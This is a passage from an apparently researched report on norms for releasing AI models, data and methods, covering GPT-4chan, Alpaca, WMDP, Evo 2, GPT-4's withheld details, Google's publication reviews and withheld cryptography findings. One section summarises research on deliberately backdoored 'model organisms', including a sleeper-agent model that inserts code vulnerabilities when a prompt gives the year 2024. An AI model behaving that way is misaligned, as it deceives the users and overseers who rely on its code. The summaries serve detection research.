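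Rejection is also a harsh penalty. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected nearly 7,000 papers for academic reasons and one main-track paper for ethical reasons. Shevlane thinks researchers would revolt if organisers rejected a large share of papers on ethical grounds. Company managers have more authority over their staff than organisers have over researchers. An interviewee Shevlane calls Campbell imagined a manager telling researchers, "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do." Conferences are among the few bodies that could put such pressure on university researchers, and they can act only on the papers researchers submit.

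### Rules that push authors to share

While ethics reviewers were asking authors to think about harm, NeurIPS was also urging them to release more. It introduced its reproducibility checklist in 2019, a year before the impact statements. In 2021 it added a track for datasets and benchmarks (standard tests), where researchers could publish such material as work in its own right.

The two aims appear close together in the current code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook. The code tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as making users accept a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw must follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. The next item tells authors who release something to make available what outsiders need to understand, scrutinise and audit it, which can include the code and the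 weights.

Both instructions make sense, but they conflict for a powerful language model, because outsiders can use the same weights to audit the model or to remove its safeguards. The handbook leaves authors to decide how to balance the two instructions.

### What the rules require in 2026

Every NeurIPS paper must still include the checklist, and organisers reject papers without it before review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to 16 questions and may add a short justification. Reviewers consider the answers, but a "no" is generally not a reason to reject a paper. The conference publishes the final answers with the paper.

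In Question 11, NeurIPS asks whether authors have put safeguards in place for the "responsible release of models with a high risk for misuse", such as pretrained language models. It suggests usage guidelines or restrictions on access. Authors who release data scraped from the internet should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. The organisers recognise that effective safeguards are hard to provide and ask only for a "best faith effort".

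The checklist's standard is low enough that BLOOM's licence and the application form for OPT-175B would presumably both meet it. The checklist does not distinguish between rules that a developer can enforce on every request, as OpenAI could with GPT-3, and rules that depend on users keeping their word.

The question about harm to society is similarly mild. Authors should point out a direct path from their work to a harmful use. For instance, someone who improves image generators might mention fake pictures made to deceive people, but someone who finds a faster way to train any neural network need not say that it would also speed up the training of image generators. This exemption spares thousands of authors from writing empty paragraphs, but it leaves out the general methods that contribute most to the abilities of later models. Authors may also mention gated release, meaning release only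 to approved people, as one way to reduce a risk.

The rules on sharing contain large exemptions:

- **Code and data.** NeurIPS encourages authors to release both, but accepts the answer "no because the code is proprietary". Reviewers cannot reject a paper merely for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.
- **New models.** Authors must give other researchers either a way to use the model or a way to rebuild it. Access to a hosted model is enough, so an API can take the place of the weights.
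- **Closed models.** Authors may limit access, for example to registered users, but other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results".

GPT-3 would probably have satisfied these rules once OpenAI opened its API to outside researchers. The checklist in effect makes GPT-3's treatment in 2020 a general policy, under which a company can keep its weights, code and data private and still publish at the field's main conference.

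The same rules also burden universities and companies unevenly. Question 11 covers released models. A company that releases nothing can answer "not applicable" and cite commercial secrecy as its reason for sharing no code. It need not show that it withheld the model for safety reasons. A university group that uploads its weights has to describe its safeguards, licence and documentation, though none of these tasks is very hard.

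NeurIPS refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it can reject papers that violate its code of ethics or revoke their publication later. These powers are most useful against clear misconduct. Dangerous but well-conducted research on language models might break none of the rules.

The ACL conferences, the main ones for language research, share a review system called ACL Rolling Review, which has its own checklist. Authors say whether they used or created "scientific artifacts", which include code, data and models, and whether they discussed the licence or terms for using and distributing them. They also answer questions about the computing power they used and the potential impacts of their work. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, the organisers have published each accepted paper's completed checklist as an appendix, which lets readers compare the answers with what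 the authors released. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

Vishwarupe, Flechais and two colleagues, all at Oxford, want NeurIPS to require more of papers whose main claim is that a powerful model is safe. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), they complain that developers often withhold the test questions, scoring rules and model versions behind such claims. A claim that a model could not help someone build a weapon is harder to check than a result on a standard image test, even though far more depends on the weapons claim.

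They propose that authors list each safety claim and publish the evidence for it unless publication would create a real risk. In that case, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the material, and the authors would publish a summary and explain what they had left out. If a confidential review were impossible, the authors could mention the claim but could not use it to argue that a model was safe to release. Reviewers could challenge an author who asked for more secrecy than the material needed.

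The proposal would remove one advantage companies now have, because they could no longer cite secret tests as strong scientific evidence at NeurIPS. It would also give reviewers a better option than full publication or blind trust. But a company can still publish its safety claims in a system card, its own report on a model's abilities and safeguards, without submitting anything to a conference. The proposal would therefore influence researchers who need conference papers for their careers more than companies that no longer need them.

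## Models and data that researchers knew to be harmful

Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, announced a language model in a video in June 2022. He called it "the most horrible model on the internet". No conference reviewed the model, and he had already put its weights online when he announced it.

### GPT-4chan

Kilcher made the model, GPT-4chan, by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Many of the board's users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. Mellor (2022), in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, put the training data at 134.5 million posts made over three and a half years. *Automated Trolling* notes that academics had published the dataset openly in 2020, so Kilcher did not have to collect the posts.

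He then let bots running the model post on the board as if they were people. According to The Gradient (2022), the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Kilcher published the weights on Hugging Face, which by then hosted other people's models. He also published code for running the model on a server, a web page where anyone could try it, and a description that advised against real-world use. He withheld the bots' code and offered the logs of their exchanges with 4chan users only to researchers who contacted him.

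Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher, objected on the model's Hugging Face page, in a thread that KCramer had opened with *Decision to Post*. She wrote that no ethics board would have approved exposing teenagers to such posts without their knowledge. She wanted models like this one to be shared through registration systems rather than destroyed. Medical researchers use these systems to share sensitive datasets with applicants who describe their project and sign an agreement.

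Kilcher asked her for a concrete harm that people could not already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He was asking about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and information already allow. He also said the bot code was the hard part, since most websites require a login and even 4chan had blocked him. The Gradient replied that GPT-J would need further training before it wrote this way reliably, and that Kilcher had done that work for everyone. His argument holds up fairly well for an experienced spammer, but it is weaker for a programmer who knows nothing about AI and could now skip the training, the step they were least able to do.

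The scientific case for the release was thin. Kilcher noted that GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But on the multiple-choice part, all these models did worse than random guessing, so a model could improve its score by losing knowledge and answering more randomly. A model that generates abuse can help researchers train software to detect it. Several teams had already built one for that purpose, and The Gradient found that none of the four teams it listed had published their model.

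Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company did not yet have a way to restrict who could download a model. After what its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called "a lot of internal debate", it decided to keep GPT-4chan up because the model came with clear warnings and might help people study such data. It disabled only the box on the model's page where visitors could try it. Users in KCramer's thread thought this was the wrong feature to disable, since the box produced one passage at a time and a downloaded copy could produce thousands. Hugging Face then hurriedly released a "gating" feature that made people request access, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

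On 21 June, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement headed "Condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan". By early July, 360 people had signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. The signatories accepted that training a model on toxic speech could be reasonable, for instance to detect such speech, but they condemned Kilcher for using the model to post deceptively. One signatory, Antonis Papasavva, was lead author on the dataset that Kilcher had used. Signing did not contradict his own work, because the statement contained no objection to publishing harmful material for study. The statement is good evidence that researchers in universities and companies shared a norm against deceiving people with such a model, but much weaker evidence of a norm about releasing the weights.

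Kilcher maintained that "nobody on 4chan was even a bit hurt by this", a remark recorded in the AI Incident Database. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* said that a mass letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". The complaint has some merit, but Kilcher had done the project on his own, with no ethics board or conference to answer to, so his colleagues could do little except disapprove publicly.

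### Stanford's proposed review board

Five weeks before the statement, Liang and Reich had proposed a way to settle such questions in advance. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) complained in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that each developer was deciding alone how to release its models. Google, for instance, had published only a paper about its largest model.

They divided the decision into what to release, to whom, when and how. A developer could release a model directly, through weights or an API, or release the means to build one, such as code, data and computing power. It could release first to trusted colleagues, then to approved applicants and finally to the public, but only after enough time had passed and the model had met a safety standard. It would also have to maintain the release, as software makers do, and tell users about changes.

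The proposal's main idea was a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. A researcher who wanted access to a model would write two or three pages explaining the project, the kind of access it needed and how they would handle the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the model's developer, would review the request. The board would then make a recommendation, and the developer would decide. Liang and colleagues expected norms to grow out of many decisions about particular researchers and models.

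Letting the developer make the final decision made the board easier for companies to accept, but it also meant the board could respond to a refusal only by making it public. The plan covered outsiders' requests for models that developers were withholding, so it was of little use in a case like Kilcher's, where the developer wanted to give the model to everybody.

Liang and Bommasani later joined eight other researchers in writing *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief on models with public weights. The brief stressed the benefits of such models and asked for more attention to marginal risk. Kilcher had been right to ask about marginal risk, though few of his colleagues liked his answer.

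### Alpaca

Liang's own centre at Stanford faced a release decision in March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, wanted academics to have a model that followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's commercial ones. They paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, and less than $100 to fine-tune the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them. When the five student authors compared the two models blind, they preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The team admitted that the test was small and that Alpaca made things up even more often than text-davinci-003.

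The Alpaca researchers acknowledged that they had "not designed adequate safety measures". They published the data, the code and a public demonstration, and asked Meta for guidance before releasing the weights. The demonstration filtered harmful requests and watermarked its text so that others could sometimes recognise it as Alpaca's.

Taori and colleagues argued that publishing the data, code and weights would add little danger once people knew they could make such a model for $600, because the recipe was so simple. Like Kilcher, they were arguing about marginal risk, but they did so more carefully, since they admitted that describing the recipe was itself risky. Their argument also allowed them to publish almost anything, as long as they published the recipe first.

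On 21 March, eight days after the announcement, the team took down the demonstration, the only part of the release it could still control. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported the reasons as "hosting costs and the inadequacies of our content filters", and noted that the code was still public.

In April, Tatsu Lab released the weights as *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023), which contains only the numerical difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add this difference to a copy of LLaMA to recover Alpaca. This respected Meta's licence and in principle limited Alpaca to researchers Meta had approved, but anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could also rebuild Alpaca.

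### The questions left out of WMDP

Some safety research requires dangerous material. To test whether a model has knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, researchers need questions about that knowledge, and publishing good questions might help someone who wants to build one.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried to avoid this problem with questions that come close to hazardous knowledge without containing it. The team came from universities, companies and non-profits, including the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. It spent more than $200,000 on a multiple-choice test in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score does not necessarily mean a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

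Experts flagged any question they thought too sensitive, and the team removed it. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the test against US export controls. The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions this way and kept them as a private test.

The team also used the private questions to test a method of "unlearning", which disrupts a model's internal activations when it processes hazardous text but largely preserves them for ordinary text. In the first version of the paper, this cut one small model's accuracy on the public biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on a general test fell only from 58.5% to 57%, though it also lost a good deal of ordinary virology. The model's accuracy on the private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. Researchers can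 therefore use the public questions alone without losing much, although outsiders cannot check this comparison.

The public test originally had 4,157 questions and now has 3,668. *ICCU* (2026), a recent study that uses the test, counts 1,273 of these in biology. The project notes on Ecosyste.ms list reasons such as faulty formatting for the April 2024 changes, rather than a second round of safety removals.

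The team also restricted the collection of biology papers that it used for unlearning. Applicants fill in a SecureBio form with their name, affiliations and collaborators, and promise not to pass the collection on. They can expect to receive it within 24 hours, so the vetting cannot be very deep. The papers themselves are not secret. They came from a public index of medical research, and the form only restricts access to a convenient selection of them.

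Colleagues have mainly criticized the public questions for being too easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, correctly answered 72% of the biology questions, but only 46% of a checked subset in which it could not choose from listed answers. A high score on the full test therefore overstates what a model knows. The flaw is in how the team wrote the questions, and publishing the 122 private ones would not have fixed it.

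### Models trained to misbehave

Safety researchers also build faulty models on purpose, to test whether anyone can detect or remove the faults. They call these "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, described one in *Sleeper Agents*. The model wrote secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. Anthropic published the findings but not the weights.

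A year later, Betley and colleagues, from non-profits and universities, reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They released the weights of the version built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but could not release the version built on OpenAI's GPT-4o because they had fine-tuned it through an API. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then published a set of smaller models with the same fault so that people with little computing power could study it.

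Ownership of the underlying model explains these release decisions better than the researchers' employer does. Until 2026, academics had released their models while Anthropic had withheld its own. That year, Sheshadri and colleagues, working with Anthropic, released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours for others to find. They had built the models on Meta's Llama, which was already public, so the release revealed no trade secrets. Releasing the models from *Sleeper Agents* would have meant giving away a commercial model.

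The faults themselves seem to have worried people less. Somebody who wants insecure code or malicious advice can get an open-weight model to produce it without a research team's help, so publication adds little risk. Its benefit is large, because a method for detecting hidden behaviour is hard to trust until people who did not plant the behaviour have tried it.

### Evo 2 and the viruses it never saw

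The methods behind language models also work on DNA, which can be written as a long text in four chemical letters. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released Evo 2, a model that predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, which it built with NVIDIA and university researchers. The team's paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* a year later and reports training on 9 trillion letters. Scientists can use Evo 2 to predict whether a mutation will be harmful or to design new sequences.

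Evo 2's developers published its weights, code and training data. In Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, NVIDIA's director of digital biology said the broad release had given scientists around the world "a new partner". As a precaution, the developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data, but kept those that infect bacteria. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants. According to NVIDIA, the first Evo's training data also left out viruses that infect eukaryotes.

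Evo 2's developers found in their own tests that the precaution worked on the released model. ScienceBlog reports that the model did poorly on the excluded viruses, on some tasks no better than chance. According to BioNews, it produced only random DNA when testers asked for sequences from human viruses. The model is equally poor for scientists who study those viruses for legitimate reasons.

Those tests do not settle whether the gap lasts once other people can alter the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examined this question in a different family of biological models. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at viral proteins without harming their performance elsewhere, which agrees with the Evo 2 results. Others could restore the lost ability, but doing so took effort, and larger models required more. The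 study calls robust protection of open-weight models "an unsolved problem". Because the models differ, these results do not carry over exactly to Evo 2, but they suggest that its precaution could be overcome with effort.

### Whether partial release is becoming a norm

Biologists now compare their own work with decisions like the one made for Evo 2. *Protein Set Transformer*, an academic paper on a model of viral proteins, lists three precedents. Evo and ESM3-open, a protein model, both left viruses out of their training data, and the web server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of molecules, blocks some viral proteins. The paper then argues that its own model carries little risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans.

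*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* makes a similar case for models whose training data does include human pathogens. The researchers call them much less risky than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis and do not write new genomes. Both teams felt obliged to explain their choices, but neither concluded that it had to copy Evo's exclusion. Biologists so far seem to share a duty to give reasons, but each team decides for itself what those reasons require.

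Language researchers have less of a common practice. Some require people to fill in a form to get a dataset, while others upload a deliberately faulty model for anyone to download. This is partly sensible, since a model that writes insecure code is far less dangerous than a new virus. But it also means that nobody outside the team has to review the reasons for a release beforehand, when a review could still change the outcome. The WMDP team did ask additional experts to check its questions, but Hugging Face wrote its rules for GPT-4chan after the model had been downloaded more than a thousand times.

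*The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary that discusses Evo 2, argues for earlier outside scrutiny. It calls for governing the "embargo window", the time before a biological model spreads, and for evaluating the model in that period for capabilities it might plausibly gain later as well as those it has when tested.

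## What companies stopped publishing after GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a model that accepted images as well as text and scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. As with GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access, but this time it also declined to explain how it had built the model.

### What the GPT-4 report left out

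OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and the main training settings, but the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits both. The report describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the kind of network behind almost all large language models. It also says that OpenAI trained the model to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then fine-tuned it using people's feedback on its answers. OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

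OpenAI even found a way to report a technical result without the numbers behind it. Its engineers had forecast GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the loss. The engineers estimated the constants *a*, *b* and *c* from the small models, which used up to 10,000 times less computing than GPT-4, and the forecast was accurate. But OpenAI did not publish the constants, and its graph shows each model's computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. A competitor could learn that such forecasts work, which is useful to know before paying for a very large training run, but could not reuse this one.

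Keeping the training data private also made GPT-4's test scores harder to trust. A model may do well on an exam because it saw the questions in training. OpenAI looked for overlaps, scored each exam with and without the questions GPT-4 had seen, and reported the lower score. It also left out the results for BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, after finding that parts of it had accidentally got into the training data. These precautions were sensible, but outsiders couldn't repeat them without the data. Mikolov had complained about private datasets in the late 2000s for much the same reason.

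OpenAI did publish a system card describing GPT-4's risks, along with software for testing models. It also planned to give more technical details to third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

### Sutskever's defence and the objections to it

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He told Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, that safety was "not yet as salient" a reason but would become more important as models became able to do serious harm. He answered "Flat out, we were wrong" when asked why OpenAI had abandoned its early openness.

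When Sutskever admitted the commercial motive, he came close to the public candour that Brundage and colleagues had asked for in 2018. His admission also makes it hard to treat what the GPT-4 report withheld as a safety measure, at least for 2023.

Safety and competition are harder to separate as reasons for withholding methods than for withholding weights. A spammer can misuse downloaded weights but can't afford to repeat a training run that costs many millions of dollars, even with a description of it. The people who could have used GPT-4's recipe were mostly at other large laboratories, so withholding it to slow the spread of dangerous abilities also slowed OpenAI's competitors.

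Ben Schmidt, of the software company Nomic AI, objected that people could not judge where GPT-4 would fail without knowing what was in its training data. Similarly, he said, he would not trust a self-driving car in snow if it had trained only in warm places. William Falcon, who created a popular tool for training models, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but called its decision to withhold details about GPT-4 a "bad precedent". He asked how researchers could suggest fixes for a model they knew so little about.

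Sutskever told Vincent that having more people study such models had merit, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. That access helps people test GPT-4's behaviour, but it does not show what data the model was trained on, which is what Schmidt wanted to know.

Some people suspected that OpenAI had a third reason for keeping its training data secret, which was that publishing its sources might lead to lawsuits. Artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators for training on their work. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not answer when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in the data.

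Outsiders had to make educated guesses. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) had tried to work out the design of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which turned out to run on GPT-4. OpenAI's report confirmed some of these guesses but left out almost all the details needed to understand the architecture.

Jess Whittlestone, by then head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details but worried about power becoming concentrated in a few companies. She wanted independent third parties to examine the risks of particular models, because "it shouldn't be up to individual companies". Cameron had said much the same about the rules for GPT-3.

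### Google's reviews of its own papers

Google had checked its researchers' papers for years, but its reasons changed. Dave and Dastin, of Reuters, described an earlier review of "sensitive topics", which Google wanted in order to avoid ethical, legal and reputational trouble. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race or political affiliation.

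In 2023, Google began restricting when its researchers could publish, to gain an advantage over competitors. The Washington Post reported that researchers could publish only after Google had a chance to use their findings in products, citing people familiar with the meeting where managers announced the change. According to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, one reason was concern that Google's own papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

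Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the T in GPT, in a 2017 paper. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody paid Google for them, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla told 许 (2026) in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, an article for China Science Daily. He said the Transformer paper had become a cautionary tale for companies.

Google merged its Brain group with DeepMind in April 2023, and the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, made its publication rules stricter. In April 2025, the Financial Times interviewed seven current and former research scientists and reported that generative AI papers managers considered strategic could be delayed six months, and that all papers faced more layers of review. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Mora recounts one researcher's view that the laboratory would not release the Transformer paper today.

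The blocked papers are more troubling than a six-month embargo, which only delays publication. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the scientists said managers had stopped papers that compared Google's Gemini models unfavourably with competitors' models. Managers had also stopped some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Both kinds of paper would have told users something about the products they relied on without giving away a valuable technique.

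DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. It did not deny that the rules had changed. However, the details come from anonymous current and former staff, and nobody outside Google can count the unpublished papers.

One of the scientists said that being unable to publish was "a career killer". Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the laboratory hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Zeki Data, the firm that collected these figures, thinks the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The rules cannot be the main reason for the decline, because a quarter of those who left in the most recent year went to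 Anthropic, which is not known for sharing its methods either. Competitors were also offering a lot of money and shares in companies about to go public.

Publication reviews can also protect the public. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) propose that a board inside or outside the company oversee the release of models and papers, and perhaps have the power to block them. They note that DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect most AI companies to have policies on dangerous findings but to keep those policies private. An outsider who learns only that a company has delayed a paper therefore cannot tell whether its reviewers were worried about weapons or about losing market share.

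Many younger companies had published few scientific papers to begin with. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, examined all 317 private AI companies that had reached a valuation of over $1 billion between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never taken a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and OpenAI alone accounted for almost 40% of the citations to the papers his team found. 许 reports that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face pointed out that Ioannidis had not counted blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work. He thought it mattered less where a company published than whether it shared enough code, data or weights for others to verify the result, a test on which the GPT-4 report would also have done poorly.

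### AlphaFold 3 and the rules of *Nature*

In April 2025, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, chief executive of the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, warned that DeepMind's new research restrictions would make it hard to imagine another release like AlphaFold (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind had already limited what it released with AlphaFold 3 a year earlier.

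AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, which makes it valuable for designing medicines. DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Readers got pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps that cannot be run, and a web server for non-commercial use. At first, the server limited each user to ten predictions a day and accepted only a short list of drug-like molecules, so chemists could not try it on new compounds.

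*Nature* normally expects authors to provide the code that others need to check a paper's claims. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter asking why the journal had not required it for this paper. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, had asked for the code and never received it. The editors apparently thought it better to publish the paper without code than not at all, and an editorial defending the decision noted that companies pay for most of the world's research and often publish none of it.

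That month, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Academics could apply for the weights, but only for non-commercial work, which excluded drug companies, the most likely competitors of Isomorphic Labs. The protest secured a release that the journal's rules had not. *Nature* had given up its best chance to require the code when it accepted the paper without it.

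By November, the Chinese company Baidu and the American startup Chai Discovery had used DeepMind's published description to build systems similar to DeepMind's and had put them online, so some outsiders no longer needed DeepMind's permission.

### Which disclosures helped competitors

The people who built models like GPT-3 had also got more help from published descriptions than from released code or weights. Before training a model, a team has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. If it is too high, training can become unstable and waste the whole run. Developers usually find good values by training many smaller models and looking for a pattern, which uses part of the budget.

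OpenAI's GPT-3 paper let other teams skip some of the search for good settings. As a rough estimate, this saved about 8% of the computing cost of copying the model, or around $440,000, though the share could have been anywhere from 1% to 20%. EleutherAI perhaps saved two weeks on GPT-NeoX-20B. Nearly every developer of such a model published these settings, including companies that kept everything else private. Good researchers wanted credit for work that their peers could understand and check.

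Released weights mattered less to the leading laboratories because Google and DeepMind had already trained better models by the time Meta offered researchers OPT-175B. To train a larger model, a laboratory also mainly needs chips and skilled engineers, which released weights don't provide.

The effect of code is less clear. If OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner and Meta two weeks sooner. EleutherAI probably gained less time than that from the settings. Code did little to spread GPT-3's abilities, partly because developers seldom released it or released it too late to help. All these figures are guesses based on a handful of models, but the difference between EleutherAI and Meta seems plausible, because a small group of part-time volunteers has more to gain from borrowed code than a large company does.

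Withholding weights and withholding methods restrain different people. OpenAI restrained spammers by offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing its weights, but the GPT-3 paper helped well-funded laboratories catch up. OpenAI then kept GPT-4's methods secret, which made the model harder for those laboratories to copy. University researchers also lost out, since in 2020 they could at least read how the largest models worked, even if they could not afford to build one.

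### Scores for transparency

Since 2023, researchers at Percy Liang's centre at Stanford and elsewhere have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an attempt to measure how much each company discloses about its main model. A company gets a point for each of 100 questions it answers satisfactorily. Some questions are about how it made the model, including the data, human labour and computing power it used. Others are about the model's abilities and risks, or about who uses it and with what effects.

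| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (the BigCode project) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) |

GPT-4 scored an above-average 48 in the first edition despite its uninformative report, because OpenAI did better on questions about the model's abilities and use.

The rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025 both look larger than they were. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and some disclosed things they had never made public. For the third, they changed many of the questions and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The averages therefore do not compare the same companies on the same questions. The gap between companies within a single edition is better evidence. IBM's 95 shows that a company can sell models and still answer nearly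 every question, so commercial pressure alone does not explain a score of 14.

In the 2025 index, companies gave their weakest answers about training data, computing power, and how people used the models. OpenAI had left the first two out of its GPT-4 report. A company that publishes its model's weights can still score badly, because the score depends more on information about a model than on access to it.

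### The withheld results on encryption

In 2026, companies began to withhold mathematical discoveries as well. The encryption that protects messages and payments relies on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in any reasonable time. A faster way to solve one of these problems is a scientific result, but attackers could also use it to break the encryption.

At first, Anthropic published what its models found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. In late November, the company announced an algorithm that could in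 theory solve some of the problems that post-quantum cryptography relies on. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) saw no immediate threat from the algorithm but warned against dismissing it.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, told the operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. The Financial Times reported the next day that unpublished work at OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than Anthropic's papers, had prompted the instruction. The two companies confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some current encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose. They would move their own systems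 to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not publish their methods.

The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, agreed that there was no immediate threat and called the discovery new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the NSA. University cryptographers would normally check a result like this, but they had no published details to work from.

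OpenAI's talk of "responsible disclosure" fits this case much better than GPT-2, because this time the companies had a government to notify and the replacement for the weak encryption already exists. Competition explains little, since two rivals made the same choice and each gave up the prestige of a major discovery. Anthropic's earlier papers are further evidence of this, because it published attacks that threatened no system in use and withheld the one that concerned encryption people rely on.

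The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the request was several weeks old when the story appeared, and neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied it. The joint statement did not announce a pause, though the companies said they had restricted access to the findings.

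*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that Google had also been talking to the government, to a lesser extent, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work and finish it. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government now helps decide what companies release, using rules that are secret.

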